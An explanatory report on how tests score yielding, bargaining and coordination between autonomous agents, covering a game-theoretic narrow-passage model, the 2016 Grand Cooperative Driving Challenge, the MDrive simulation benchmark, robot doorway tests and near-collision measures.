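# How tests measure yielding, bargaining and coordination between AI agents

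## What yielding, coordination and bargaining are, and how they are scored

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it on somebody's behalf, such as a driverless car, a program that haggles over a price or a coding assistant that edits files. Agents from different companies increasingly meet on roads, in markets and in shared software projects. Nobody designed them to work together, and they often have no common rule to follow. Over the past two decades, researchers have built tests for such meetings, from robot-car competitions to negotiation tournaments between language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots). The tests differ widely, but a few ideas from game theory cover most of what they measure. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

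If two driverless cars meet head-on where parked vehicles leave room for only one, and neither has right of way, one has to yield, which means giving up or delaying its own move so that the other can go first. If both hold back, or both push in and block each other, they are in deadlock, meaning that neither makes progress. In this report, a partner is any other agent that the tested agent meets, whether it helps, competes or does both, so each car is the other's partner.

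Real driverless cars can deadlock. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video from Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo and a Zoox, driverless taxis from two companies, met head-on between rows of parked cars while a Tesla Cybercab sat stuck at the side. The Zoox gradually reversed until a parked car behind it left no more room. The Waymo kept closing the gap, although it had space to pass alongside. The street was still blocked when the video ended, even though the Zoox had yielded. Cars from the same company can also deadlock. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that sat motionless at a junction until one turned right. Clips like these show that deadlock happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

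### The passage as a game

A test needs a score for each possible outcome. Suppose two cars decide at the same moment whether to go or wait, and each car's score is the number of seconds it loses. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes loses nothing and the car that waits loses 5 seconds. If both wait, each loses 10 seconds. If both go, they collide, which counts as a loss of 100 seconds for each. The table gives car A's loss first and car B's second.

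| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | 100, 100 | 0, 5 |
| Car A waits | 5, 0 | 10, 10 |

Expressing the harm of a crash in seconds puts delay and danger on one scale. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, do the same in the controller of a real vehicle, also using 100 seconds. Their model descends from Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The passage differs from Chicken only in the outcome when both sides give way. Two drivers who both swerve do tolerably well, but two cars that both wait each do worse than if the other had gone first.

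The game has two stable outcomes in which one car goes and the other waits. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither car can reduce its penalty by changing only its own choice. But two identical cars with no rule have no basis for picking one outcome over the other. That leaves a symmetric equilibrium, in which each car goes with the same probability p. Against such a partner, the average penalty is 100p for going and 5p + 10(1 − p) for waiting. A car has reason to randomise only if the two are equal, so 100p = 10 − 5p, and p = 10/105, about 9.5%.

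Both cars then go, and collide, in 0.9% of meetings. Both wait, and end in deadlock, in 81.9%. One car passes while the other yields in the remaining 17.2%. A tester who counted only collisions would find 99.1% of meetings free of them and might judge the cars competent despite the deadlocks. The average penalty is about 9.5 seconds per car, compared with 10 seconds if neither car ever moved.

A larger penalty for collisions makes the deadlock worse. If the penalty is C seconds, each car goes with probability p = 10/(C + 5). At 1,000 seconds, the cars collide in about one meeting in 10,000, and both wait in 98% of meetings. Roboticists call a related failure the Freezing Robot Problem. As Soni and Fox describe it, pedestrians learn that a vehicle will always stop for them, so they step out every time and the vehicle stalls. Their remedy is for the vehicle to keep a small chance of not yielding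 at every step of its approach.

The collision rate also depends on the test's time limit. A test that stops after one decision gives the 0.9% rate. If the same two cars chose again with the same probabilities after every stall, until at least one of them went, 5% of meetings would end in a crash.

Engineers have several ways to break a deadlock between cars. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) considers four cars at a junction with no clear order of priority. Deterministic choices alone cannot rule out deadlock, so a stuck car accelerates with a probability of one in four. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) uses a tactic of human drivers, who edge forward to find out whether the others will let them through. *A-DRIVE* (2022) relies mostly on explicit rules for cars that exchange messages.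 When two cars meet face to face, the one nearer a passing place backs up. A lone car facing a queue backs up, and random numbers settle ties at the stop line.

A shared rule is by far the most effective of these in the passage game. If the first car to arrive goes first, it doesn't wait and the other car waits 5 seconds, so the average delay falls from about 9.5 seconds to 2.5. But both cars must know the rule and agree on who arrived first. If both claim to have been first in one meeting out of a hundred, the collisions add about a second to the average, and if it happens in seven out of a hundred, the rule is hardly better than the gamble.

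### Coordination, bargaining and social dilemmas

Two people walking towards each other on a pavement also have to get past each other, but neither cares which side they take as long as they don't collide. Game theorists call this pure coordination. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a coordination problem more generally as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria, where the players reach one only if they all aim for it. (An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.) In *The Sidewalk Problem*, Isele and Fujimura turned the pavement encounter into a benchmark for learning agents. They point out that the difficulty disappears once each agent knows the other's habit, for example that both move to their left.

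The narrow passage is harder because each car does better by going first. That makes it a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient outcomes that the agents rank differently. Deadlock delays the two cars by a total of 20 seconds and an orderly pass delays them by 5, so agreement creates a surplus of 15 seconds, the total gain over having no deal. The car that goes first gets 10 of those seconds and the car that yields gets 5.

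*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines a bargaining problem as a set of feasible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each side receives if they fail to agree. In price negotiations, this failure is called an impasse. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known way to choose among the agreements, selects the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In the passage example, a fixed order gains one car 10 seconds and the other 5, for a product of 50. A fair coin toss that both cars can see gains each an average of 7.5 seconds, for a product of 56.25, so the toss is the better agreement by this measure.

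Tossing a coin works because the cars are alike, but Stastny and colleagues study games in which the players differ. In one, the players can settle on an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, or on one worth 2 to each, and both get nothing if their choices don't match. Someone who wants the largest total would pick the first outcome, and someone who wants to do the best for the worse-off player would pick the second. Maximising the Nash product means tossing a coin between them, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. Each principle has serious defenders, so two developers could choose different ones in good faith, and their agents would then fail to agree even though neither tried to cheat.

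Board games can have the same structure. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a paper on a variant of the strategy game Diplomacy, analyzes a small map where two players border the same neutral province. Each player would rather be the one to take the province, but peace is an equilibrium whichever of them does. If they settle on neither arrangement, the result is wasteful for both.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Suppose the cars meet instead at a congested crossroads, where each can creep into the junction early, saving itself 2 seconds and delaying the other by 5. Creeping saves those 2 seconds whatever the other car does, but when both creep, each ends up 3 seconds worse off than if both had held back. The passage is not a social dilemma, because pushing in helps only if the other car waits, and it is also a failure if both wait.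 The crossroads and the passage are both mixed-motive situations, because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

At the crossroads, a car that gave the other's delay the same weight as its own would never creep, but this kind of consideration would barely help in the passage. If both cars there try to minimise their combined delay, still with no rule and no signal, and both use the same probability of going, the best value is 1/14, about 7.1%. They then deadlock in 86.2% of meetings, slightly more often than the selfish pair. Christoph Killing, who led a Carnegie Mellon University project on this kind of street, similarly told Tech Briefs that two vehicles that care only about safety will both pull over. A test that rewards agents for being considerate may therefore be a poor measure of whether they can get past each other.

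### What the designer of a test has to choose

The easiest partner to obtain for an agent is a copy of it. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with partners from its own training run. Cross-play uses partners that somebody trained or built separately, such as the other entrants in a competition. Designers can also test every agent with the same fixed set of partners, called a background population. This makes entrants comparable, but their scores then depend on which partners the designers picked. Isele and Fujimura used simple stand-ins. One moved at random and mostly served as an obstacle, and another kept recalculating its shortest route around the tested agent. They complain of a chicken-and-egg problem, since an agent can't learn to deal with intelligent partners until somebody has built such partners.

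Human partners are the most realistic but also the most awkward to test with. Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second, with an operator on board who could cut the power at any moment. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested crossings. The model matched their behaviour best when it treated a collision as equal to a 3-second delay, a figure that Soni and Fox find surprisingly small. People may have been avoiding closeness as well as impact. The safety precautions also changed how they behaved, because they knew that the vehicle would not hit them. In all three cases where the operator had to stop it, the pedestrian admitted to having tested the operator on purpose.

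Any partner has to be able to react to the agent being tested. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. Other tests score the agent on a fixed recording, where an oncoming driver who waited will wait again however badly the tested car behaves. A recording can show whether an agent's choices resemble a human's, but no new deadlock can occur in it.

Scores also depend on whose results count. A designer can reward an agent for its own success plus some fraction α of its partner's, so that α = 0 gives a purely individual score and α = 1 counts both equally. Isele and Fujimura let one learning program control two walkers but gave only one walker a steady reward for approaching its goal. The program learned to move the other walker out of the way and leave it there. This is a success if only the favoured walker is scored, but a score for the pair would show that the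 other walker never reached its goal.

The relative weight of different failures matters just as much. Killing's team penalized a crash at speed more than running out of time. The sidewalk benchmark deducts 0.01 points for each step and 0.5 for a collision. A trial lasts up to 300 steps, so standing still throughout would lose 3 points (before any discounting of later rewards), six times the penalty for a collision. Isele and Fujimura kept the penalty for delay high because agents can otherwise learn to stand still for the entire trial. An agent that does well on one of these scales could look reckless or timid on the other. Some tests need further measures, such as time-to-collision for near misses in traffic or the share of the surplus that each negotiator gets.

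Designers also decide whether the agents can communicate and whether they will meet again. In the passage, a message can replace the gamble with a shared coin toss or a promise to take turns, provided that both sides understand it and keep to it. At the crossroads, repeated meetings can give agents a reason not to creep. Suppose that creeping once makes the partner creep at every later meeting. The agent that crept first gains 2 seconds now but loses 3 seconds at each later meeting, so holding back is the better choice if the chance of another meeting is at least 40%. Repetition and contracts are both cooperation mechanisms, which are rules added to a game that can make cooperation the self-interested choice.

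These choices help explain how an agent can score well with one partner and badly with another. Suppose one company's cars follow the rule that the first to arrive goes first, and another company's cars let the northbound car go first. Each fleet does well in self-play, with an average loss of 2.5 seconds. When a car from one fleet meets a car from the other in the passage, the two rules agree only half the time. In a quarter of meetings both cars go, and in another quarter both wait. The average loss is then almost 29 seconds, three times as bad as with no rule at all.

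Trained agents show milder versions of this. Killing's team gave each simulated car a setting for how cooperatively it should drive and hid it from the other car. Their strongest policy got through more than 99% of the time when its own setting was at the best value. The team also reported how far success fell in less favourable pairings, which a single average would have concealed. Stastny and colleagues trained agents in separate runs with the same learning method, then paired agents from different runs. In a repeated social dilemma, these pairs cooperated. In the repeated game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, different runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. Each outcome worked in self-play, but agents from runs with different outcomes failed when paired.

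## Rival teams scored on cooperation: the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge

In the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, cars from rival teams drove on the same road and had to cooperate, using a radio link and a common set of messages. The first edition took place in Helmond, in the Netherlands, in May 2011, according to Uhlemann's *Cooperative Driving Challenge*. It covered only platooning, in which cars follow one another closely and exchange data by radio to react quickly to the car ahead. The 2016 edition added manoeuvres in which one car must make room for another. European teams brought cars with their own control software and drove them together for two days on the A270 highway between Helmond and Eindhoven.

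The organisers wanted to rank the teams, but a car can merge into a line of traffic only if another car makes room, so an excellent car could fail and a mediocre one do well because of their partners. Applus IDIADA, a vehicle-testing company and partner in the project, wrote in *The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (2016) that the winner should be the team best able to support the others, rather than the one with the most robust car. The scoring rules only partly followed that aim.

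### Two lanes into one, and a junction without lights

*Cooperative automated maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2017) describes two scored scenarios. In the highway scenario, two platoons approached roadworks that closed the left lane. The left platoon drove at 80 km/h and the right one at 60 km/h until a roadside transmitter warned both and lowered the speed to 40 km/h. The organisers put a pace car at the head of each platoon to control its speed and position, so that every run began in much the same way. The plan for the event, *Specification of Scenarios* (Didoff, 2014), adds that the pace cars should line up the platoons so that the left one always needed gaps in the right one to merge into.

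The merge begins when the left pace car sends a request to the right-hand platoon. Each right-hand car picks the nearest car ahead of it in the left lane and broadcasts that car's identity number. If that car accepts, the right-hand car drops back to leave space behind its new partner. All the right-hand cars do this at once. The left-hand cars then open the rest of the space one at a time, starting from the front, by dropping back from the cars they will merge behind. When a gap is large enough, the right-hand car sends its partner a safe-to-merge message. The partner signals that it is merging and moves over, and the next car in the left lane can begin.

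This order is a compromise. If all the cars made their full gaps at once, the delays would add up along the line and the last cars would have to brake very hard. Merging strictly one car at a time would avoid that but take too long. The pairing also prevents confusion, because a car that received several safe-to-merge messages wouldn't know which gap was meant for it.

Cars could use the standard European messages to report their position or warn of a hazard, but not to propose or accept a pairing. i-GAME, the European research project behind the challenge, therefore defined a new lane-change message containing the partner's identity number and the status of the merge. The cars sent this message up to 25 times a second.

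The other scenario was a T-junction without traffic lights. All the cars entered a marked zone around it at the same moment, on course to collide unless they adjusted their speed. Under Didoff's plan, they would enter at 30 km/h, and no car could react to the others' messages until all had entered. The organisers could order a restart if the cars arrived unevenly. At the event, the car from the side road was the organisers' pace car and had priority. The two competing cars were on the main road and their paths didn't cross, so each only had to let the pace car through.

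The organisers' own solution is a form of car-following in which a competing car behaves as if the pace car were ahead of it in the same lane, and keeps a virtual gap to it. This gap is the distance the pace car has driven since entering the zone, minus the distance the competing car has driven, minus one car length. (If the cars' distances to the crossing point differ, the formula rescales the pace car's distance.) When both cars are at the entry line, neither has driven any distance in the zone, so the gap for a 4.5 m car is −4.5 m. The competing car slows down until the virtual gap equals the gap it would keep behind a real car on the highway, ideally without any car having to stop.

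Everyone had agreed before the start who should yield in each scenario. The pace car had priority at the junction, and on the highway the right-hand platoon had to let the left-hand one in. A shared rule like this removes the deadlock in the narrow passage. The challenge tested whether cars from different teams could carry out such a rule with the right timing. In a further demonstration, the cars made way for a fire engine. This was perhaps the clearest case of yielding on the programme, but Didoff's plan did not score it.

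### Ten technical criteria, a panel and a vote

Technical performance counted most toward the score. Ploeg and colleagues report ten technical criteria, seven for individual cars and three for groups. Measurements included following distance, maximum speed, comfort and conformance to the message protocol. A panel of academics also judged how well each car and its driver kept each other informed, for example when the driver had to take back control. The teams provided the remaining marks by ranking one another on willingness to cooperate and give feedback.

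Comfort, for example, was a group criterion. The judges computed a comfort score for each car from its measured accelerations, then averaged the scores over each platoon to get the group score. This gives a team a reason to avoid making the cars behind it brake hard. But every member of a platoon gets the same group score, so it affects how those teams rank against each other only if they drive with different partners in different runs.

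The vote among teams measured helpfulness more directly, including help that no sensor records, such as finding a fault in another team's messages. Each team had to give every other team a different rank, which stopped them from all awarding each other full marks but also let a team gain by ranking a close rival low. With ten teams, a team ranked first by all nine others would have a total of 9 on that criterion. If one hostile voter ranked it last instead, its total would rise to 17, where the worst possible total is 81. This distortion is modest unless several teams do the same.

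The individual criterion that Ploeg and colleagues explain in full is following distance. A car should keep a desired distance equal to a standstill distance plus a time gap multiplied by its speed:

desired distance = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance was typically 2 to 3 metres and the time gap less than a second. With 2.5 m and 0.8 s, a car should stay about 11.4 m behind the car in front at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and 20.3 m behind at 80 km/h. A longer gap is safer but reduces the number of cars the road can carry. At 40 km/h, about 2,500 cars, each 4.5 m long, can pass a given point per hour with the 11.4 m gap, but fewer than 1,500 can with twice that gap.

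At each moment, the judges' software subtracted the desired distance from the measured one to find the error. A small error earned a reward. A separate penalty depended on how the error compared with the margin between the desired distance and a shorter safety distance. If the safety distance at 40 km/h were 7 m, for instance, a car could come 4.4 m closer than desired before it reached the limit. The score for one run, which the organisers called a heat, was:

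heat score = average reward − worst penalty, but never less than zero

Suppose rewards and penalties both run from 0 to 1. One car follows almost perfectly and averages a reward of 0.9, but it brakes late once and gets a penalty of 0.6, so its score is 0.3. Another car hangs back throughout and averages only 0.5, but it never comes too close, so it has no penalty and wins with 0.5. The formula favours steady driving over excellent driving with one lapse, which is sensible for cars a few metres apart.

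Only the worst moment counts towards the penalty, so a second lapse no worse than the first adds nothing to it. This score also cannot fall below zero, so once the penalty exceeds any average the car can still reach, the score will be zero however the car drives for the rest of the heat.

Following distance also depends on the car in front. If that car brakes erratically, the gap behind it shrinks however good the follower's software is. Didoff's plan would have avoided much of this problem by scoring only the car directly behind an organisers' pace car. The plan also measured distance only after the cars had reached the roadworks, so a team couldn't lose points for opening a gap for another car. But scoring only one follower per run produces much less data.

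### The result, and the trouble with the logs

The team from Halmstad in Sweden won overall among ten competing teams, according to ERTICO's *The Halmstad Team from Sweden won the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2016* (2016). Hardware trouble kept one team off the road on both days and another off it on the second day, and the organisers left both teams out of the ranking. No safety incidents occurred. The overall ranking combined the driving with the panel's marks and the rivals' votes, so first place doesn't by itself establish that Halmstad's car was the best at merging.

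The organisers had planned to score the technical criteria automatically, from data recorded by the competitors' cars, the pace cars and roadside equipment, and to show teams and spectators the results straight after each heat. Ploeg and colleagues call the use of the competitors' logs only partially successful, because some logs were missing and others had gaps or wrong values. Experts therefore also judged by eye from beside the track, from inside the pace cars and through roadside cameras.

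The scoring formula makes bad data especially harmful. In a heat with a thousand readings, one false reading changes the average reward by at most a thousandth of the scale. But if that reading wrongly puts the car inside the safety distance, the car can incur the full penalty, as it would for a real near miss. A formula based on the worst full second, for example, would be less sensitive to a single wrong value but might miss a very brief lapse.

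Human drivers were more involved than the word "automated" suggests. To take part, a car needed only automatic speed control. Automatic steering was optional and did not affect a team's score, so in some cars a person may have steered the lane change. Every car also had a driver who could take over with the pedals, the steering wheel or an emergency button. This was the right precaution, but it means that the clean safety record can't be credited to the automation alone.

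The organisers also assumed that every car would cooperate. Ploeg and colleagues write that a car in mixed traffic should switch to a reduced mode, but they place that outside the scope of their work. The 2014 plan was more ambitious and included vehicles at the junction that neither competed nor communicated. We therefore can't tell from the 2016 results how these cars would have behaved next to a driver who saw the gap open and took it.

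### MDrive: many more runs, but no rivals

A later contest, *MDrive*, tested cooperative driving in a closed-loop simulation. Mobility Lab, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took entries from March to May 2026. DriveX, a workshop on cooperative driving scheduled for that June, listed *MDrive* among its competitions and offered prizes of $300.

*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 225 scenarios, based on an official American classification of situations that lead to crashes and on recordings of connected vehicles on real roads. Up to eight cars in a scene can share what they see or negotiate. The two measures are the success rate, which is the percentage of trials in which a car reaches its goal safely within the time limit, and a driving score that falls with collisions and traffic violations.

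The time limit matters because it makes a deadlock count as a failure. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different simulator test, in which one car at a time drove 85 routes. A program called TCP had the best infraction record of all the systems compared, but it ended blocked or out of time on 41 routes. The paper's own system, also called CoSel, did so on 18.

Coscoy and colleagues conclude that systems generally do better when cars communicate than when each car drives alone. But sharing what the cars see doesn't always improve driving, and negotiation helps overall but worsens results in complex, dense traffic. Li and colleagues reprint the benchmark's scores and add CoSel, which came out later. The table gives success rates in per cent for the benchmark's three groups of scenarios.

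| System | InterDrive (46 scenarios) | Interaction (112) | V2XPnP (67) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, each car alone | 67.8 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| CoSel's planner, each car alone | 78.8 | 65.6 | 71 | 72 |
| CoDriving, shared perception | 66.1 | 70.5 | 82.8 | 73.2 |
| Negotiation by language models | 76.9 | 51.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| Rule-based variant of the same system | 75.1 | 53.7 | 73.1 | 67.3 |
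| CoSel with messages | 81.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 78.1 |

Cooperation doesn't account for all the differences between rows. CoSel's planner succeeds almost as often without any messages as CoDriving does with shared perception, so a good planner working alone can evidently nearly match a weaker one that gets help. The language-model system does well on InterDrive but has the lowest success rate in the table on Interaction, which fits the warning about negotiation. However, its rule-based variant does nearly as badly there, so the language model is probably not the main reason.

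A cleaner comparison runs the same system with and without messages from the other cars. In the InterDrive scenarios, 21 of 175 cars hit another vehicle without the messages, and 8 of 175 did with them. That is 7.4 fewer per hundred cars, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 13.9, so the benefit looks real but its size is very uncertain. The messages contained what each car saw, what it planned to do and an order of priority, and this comparison can't separate the effects of these three parts.

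CoSel gives priority to the car with the earliest estimated arrival at the point of conflict, and breaks ties by the cars' index numbers. The other car treats the conflict area as an obstacle until the first has passed. Li and colleagues added the rule to prevent deadlocks between cautious cars. If the car with priority can't move, a time-out allows the order to change. Li and colleagues assume that the cars' messages arrive at every decision step, which the Helmond organisers could not assume with real radios.

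MDrive also differs from the Helmond event in that each entry controls several vehicles at once, so the cooperating cars in a scene all come from the same developer. Because this is self-play, the MDrive scores can't show whether CoSel would work smoothly with a rival's cars that gave priority to the car on the right.

### What a vehicle competition is worth as a test

The cars at Helmond came from different builders, which makes the challenge a rare example of cross-play with physical cars. The teams wrote their own controllers, and the cars had to work together despite different brakes, different engines and imperfect radio links. The faulty logs and hardware failures are also results, because a simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include.

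However, the teams had attended workshops together, and the organisers had given them an online tool for testing their software with one another without revealing how it worked. A good performance was therefore evidence that separately built cars can cooperate after months of joint preparation with a common rulebook, but two companies' taxis that meet in a narrow street may have had no joint preparation and no common rulebook.

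Competition also gives developers a reason to look for weaknesses in the rules, which a laboratory test with friendly partners doesn't. Teams that want to win will notice if they can gain by hanging back or giving a rival a low vote. At Helmond, however, the organisers made cooperation part of the score, so the judges wanted cars to open gaps for competitors. The competition therefore shows how well cars yield when their developers are rewarded for it, whereas a driver who makes room on an ordinary road loses a few seconds and gets no points.

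The biggest drawback is the small number of runs. In the passage game, the two cars that gamble on who goes first collide in 0.9% of meetings, so a competition with 20 such meetings would have an 83% chance of no collisions. Even if 20 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 225 failure-free runs, that upper limit falls to about 1.3%. Runs with the same few cars on the same road are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

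Pace cars and restarts make heats comparable, which a fair ranking requires. They also remove some of the hardest parts of a real encounter, such as a car that arrives late or at an awkward speed. Referees can make up for bad data during a competition, as they did at Helmond, but nobody can apply exactly the same judgement to new software a year later.

Simulation could avoid some of these costs. The teams' practice tool could already put simulated cars from rival teams into a shared scene and pass messages between them. Scored sessions in simulation could provide hundreds of repeatable encounters between independently built systems. The few expensive days on the road could then be used to look for faults that only real cars and radios produce.

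## Simulated doorways, narrow streets and traffic

When two people reach a doorway together, one usually slows down just enough for the other to go through first. Robots often collide or deadlock there. Simulators are convenient for testing yielding because they can repeat such a meeting thousands of times without damaging anything. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research. Its social mini-games are encounters in tight spaces, usually involving two to four robots, such as at a doorway, in a hallway or where two corridors cross.

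### Doorways and hallways

A robot's preferred trajectories are the timed paths it would follow if nothing were in its way. A social mini-game occurs when every preferred trajectory of one robot overlaps with every preferred trajectory of another for some length of time, so that they will collide unless at least one of them changes its plan. For example, two robots are in a social mini-game if both would pass through a narrow doorway in the fifth second of a run and neither has another route that is equally good. They wouldn't be in one if the second robot were due in the eighth second, or if it could use another door without losing time.

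Encounters are hardest when the robots are in equivalent positions, like the two identical cars in the narrow passage. Chandra and colleagues measure this symmetry as the angle between the line joining the robots and the direction of their relative motion. The angle is zero when two robots approach a crossing at right angles and equal speed, each 4 m away. If one of them is 6 m away, the angle is about 11 degrees and the nearer robot can go first.

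The survey's test library, SMGLib, has nine kinds of scenario. Five are set in tight spaces: a doorway, an intersection, a hallway with two-way traffic, a sharp corner that two robots round in the same direction, and a blind corner that they approach from opposite directions. The other four have heavier traffic, which moves at random, in parallel, at right angles or in a circle.

Chandra and colleagues define six measures, three of which come from general robot navigation: the average change in a robot's speed, the distance between its path and the ideal one, and its delay compared with making the trip alone. These three give little information about who gave way. If each of two robots needs 10 seconds alone, and one takes 10 seconds while the other takes 14, the average delay is 2 seconds, the same as if both take 12. A robot that waits on its path for half a minute and then continues has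 no path deviation. A robot can even improve its speed score by waiting longer. If it stops from 1 m/s and later returns to that speed, its speed changes by a total of 2 m/s, which averages 0.2 m/s per second over a ten-second trip. If it waits ten seconds longer, the average halves and its driving counts as smoother.

The remaining measures are meant for tight spaces. Flow rate is the number of robots that get through a gap, divided by the width of the gap and the time they take. Two robots that clear a doorway 0.8 m wide in 5 seconds have a flow rate of 0.5 robots per metre per second. Influence comes closest to showing which robot yielded. To calculate a robot's influence, researchers rerun the simulation without it and add up how much the other robots' commands change. If robot A brakes for robot B, and B drives as it would alone, B has a high influence score and A has none.

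Fairness compares each robot's reward with what it would have received under the best joint plan, which can give some robots more weight than others. The survey's example is an ambulance robot meeting a delivery robot. Suppose each robot earns 10 points for going first and 6 for going second, and the ambulance's reward counts three times as much. The best plan sends the ambulance first, and following it gives a fairness of 1. If the delivery robot goes first, the ambulance gets 40% less than under the plan and the delivery robot gets 67% more, so fairness drops to about 0.47. The score therefore reflects whether the right robot yielded, as long as the weights are set correctly. But if the two robots count equally, both orders are equally good, and the score depends on which one the tester used as the reference.

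SMGLib's comparison tested three methods with two robots in a doorway, an intersection and a hallway, with no other moving obstacles. CADRL is a collision-avoidance program trained in advance by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). IMPC-DR repeatedly plans ahead, divides the free space between the robots and intervenes when it detects an approaching deadlock. ORCA-MAPF restricts each robot to speeds and directions that avoid collisions, and uses a separate route planner when a group of robots is at risk of deadlock. The comparison did not measure fairness or influence.

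IMPC-DR did best. Chandra and colleagues report that it typically reached the goal every time, without collisions or deadlocks. CADRL changed speed the least but was at some risk of deadlock. ORCA-MAPF handled deadlocks poorly, had a low success rate in several set-ups and was the slowest by the makespan ratio, a measure based on when the last robot arrives. But the survey cites tests in simpler or empty spaces in which adding the route planner raised ORCA's success rate from 15% to 99%.

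The detailed figures cover only cases with a 100% success rate, so they can't be used to rank the methods on collisions or deadlocks. They also understate delay, because a method that often jams in doorways is left out of the doorway figures rather than recorded with a long delay.

IMPC-DR's success at the doorway depends partly on a built-in convention that the robot on the left goes first. That works if both robots run IMPC-DR, as they apparently did here, but the survey also describes a method based on a right-hand rule. If two robots used different methods, they could face the same problem as two car fleets with different priority rules. SMGLib's comparison doesn't include such mixed pairs.

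### A narrow street with an unknown partner

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) simulates two cars driving towards each other in one shared lane on a residential street. Six to eight parked cars stand along each side, with gaps where a moving car can pull in. Neither moving car has priority, and they can't exchange messages. About every quarter of a second, each chooses to continue at up to 8 m/s, pull over to the right or stop in the lane. The exact timing varies at random, so a car can't rely on the other deciding at the same moment.

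Each car has a cooperativeness setting c, from 0 to 0.5, which the other car can't observe. Within 80 m of each other, a car earns a reward in proportion to:

(1 − c) × its own speed + c × the other car's speed

Suppose one car drives at 8 m/s while the other stands still. With c = 0, a car's weighted speed is 8 if it goes and 0 if it waits, so it gains nothing by yielding. With c = 0.3, the values are 5.6 and 2.4. With c = 0.5, the weighted speed is 4 whichever car goes first.

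At the end of a run, success adds 8 points and running out of time subtracts 3. A collision subtracts as many points as the car's speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 3. A bump at walking pace therefore loses the same 3 points as a standoff, which makes sense for training but would be a poor way to judge a real taxi.

Killing and colleagues tried six settings for each car, which gave 36 pairings, and tested each pairing from 1,000 starting positions. Their best learned driver succeeded 99.5% of the time when its own setting was 0.3, whatever the other car's setting. They also averaged results over several stages of training and three training runs for each learning method. The spread in the table is how much success varied towards the most extreme pairings.

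| Driver | Success (%) | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: pull over when the other car is within 90 m | 89.10 | – |
| Rule: head for the farthest gap it can safely reach | 96.40 | – |
| DQN, each car trained separately | 97.30 | 6.31 |
| SQL, each car trained separately | 97.11 | 5.74 |
| DASAC, self-play | 99.09 | 5.53 |
| DASAC, paired with another training run | 99.05 | 3.06 |

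DASAC was the team's own learning method. During training, a second program that graded the driver's choices had access to the other car's hidden setting. The driver never did, so it had to infer the other car's intentions from that car's movements. About 9 out of 1,000 meetings failed with this method, compared with 36 under the better of the two rules.

The rules failed mostly when the street looked nearly the same from both ends, which gave the two cars the same options. This is the symmetry problem from the doorway. The learned drivers could break the tie even when both cars had the same program and setting. Killing and colleagues assume the drivers reacted to small details of each other's movements, although the paper doesn't test this directly.

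The last row is a limited form of cross-play. Drivers from different training runs did as well as copies of the same driver, and their results varied less between pairings. Killing and colleagues' explanation is that a flaw shared by both cars is worse than a flaw in one, because a partner without it can compensate. But all these partners were trained by the same method, with the same rewards, sensors and available actions, so the row doesn't show how a DASAC car would fare against another company's car.

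The separate settings also show which car is delayed by yielding, which a success rate alone would not. More cooperative cars took longer to get through. These results are from 2021 and involved two cars on a straight street with no human drivers, so they are weak evidence of how well today's driverless cars would do. The design is still useful because it lets testers vary a partner's willingness to yield.

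### Near-collisions

A test in which almost every run succeeds needs a finer measure than the number of crashes. Traffic engineers often use two measures of near-collision. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their speed and direction. When one follows the other, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 12 m/s that is 30 m behind another at 7 m/s is closing at 5 m/s, so its time to collision is 6 seconds. Two cars 40 m apart, driving towards each other at 8 m/s each, close at 16 m/s and would collide in 2.5 seconds.

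Post-encroachment time is the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next reaching it. If one car clears the middle of a junction at 12.0 seconds and a crossing car reaches it at 13.5 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. The vehicles don't have to be on a collision course, which makes the measure useful at junctions, where paths cross at an angle.

Neither number shows who yielded. At a junction where a car on the main road has priority over a car from a side road, the main-road car may drive through at a steady speed while the side-road car waits, then follows 1.5 seconds later. Or the side-road car may push in, forcing the main-road car to brake and come through 1.5 seconds later. The post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds in both cases. It can also be 1.5 seconds when neither car changes its speed and they happen to arrive at different times.

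Time to collision has the same weakness. For the head-on cars above, it is 2.5 seconds whichever car is about to pull over. Whether a car should have yielded depends on a traffic rule or an agreement, and neither formula includes one.

A deadlock looks safe by both measures. When two cars stand nose to nose, their closing speed is zero, so they have no time to collision. They also have no post-encroachment time, because neither car leaves the spot. Dropping these runs as missing data would improve the average, much as dropping failed doorway runs does in SMGLib.

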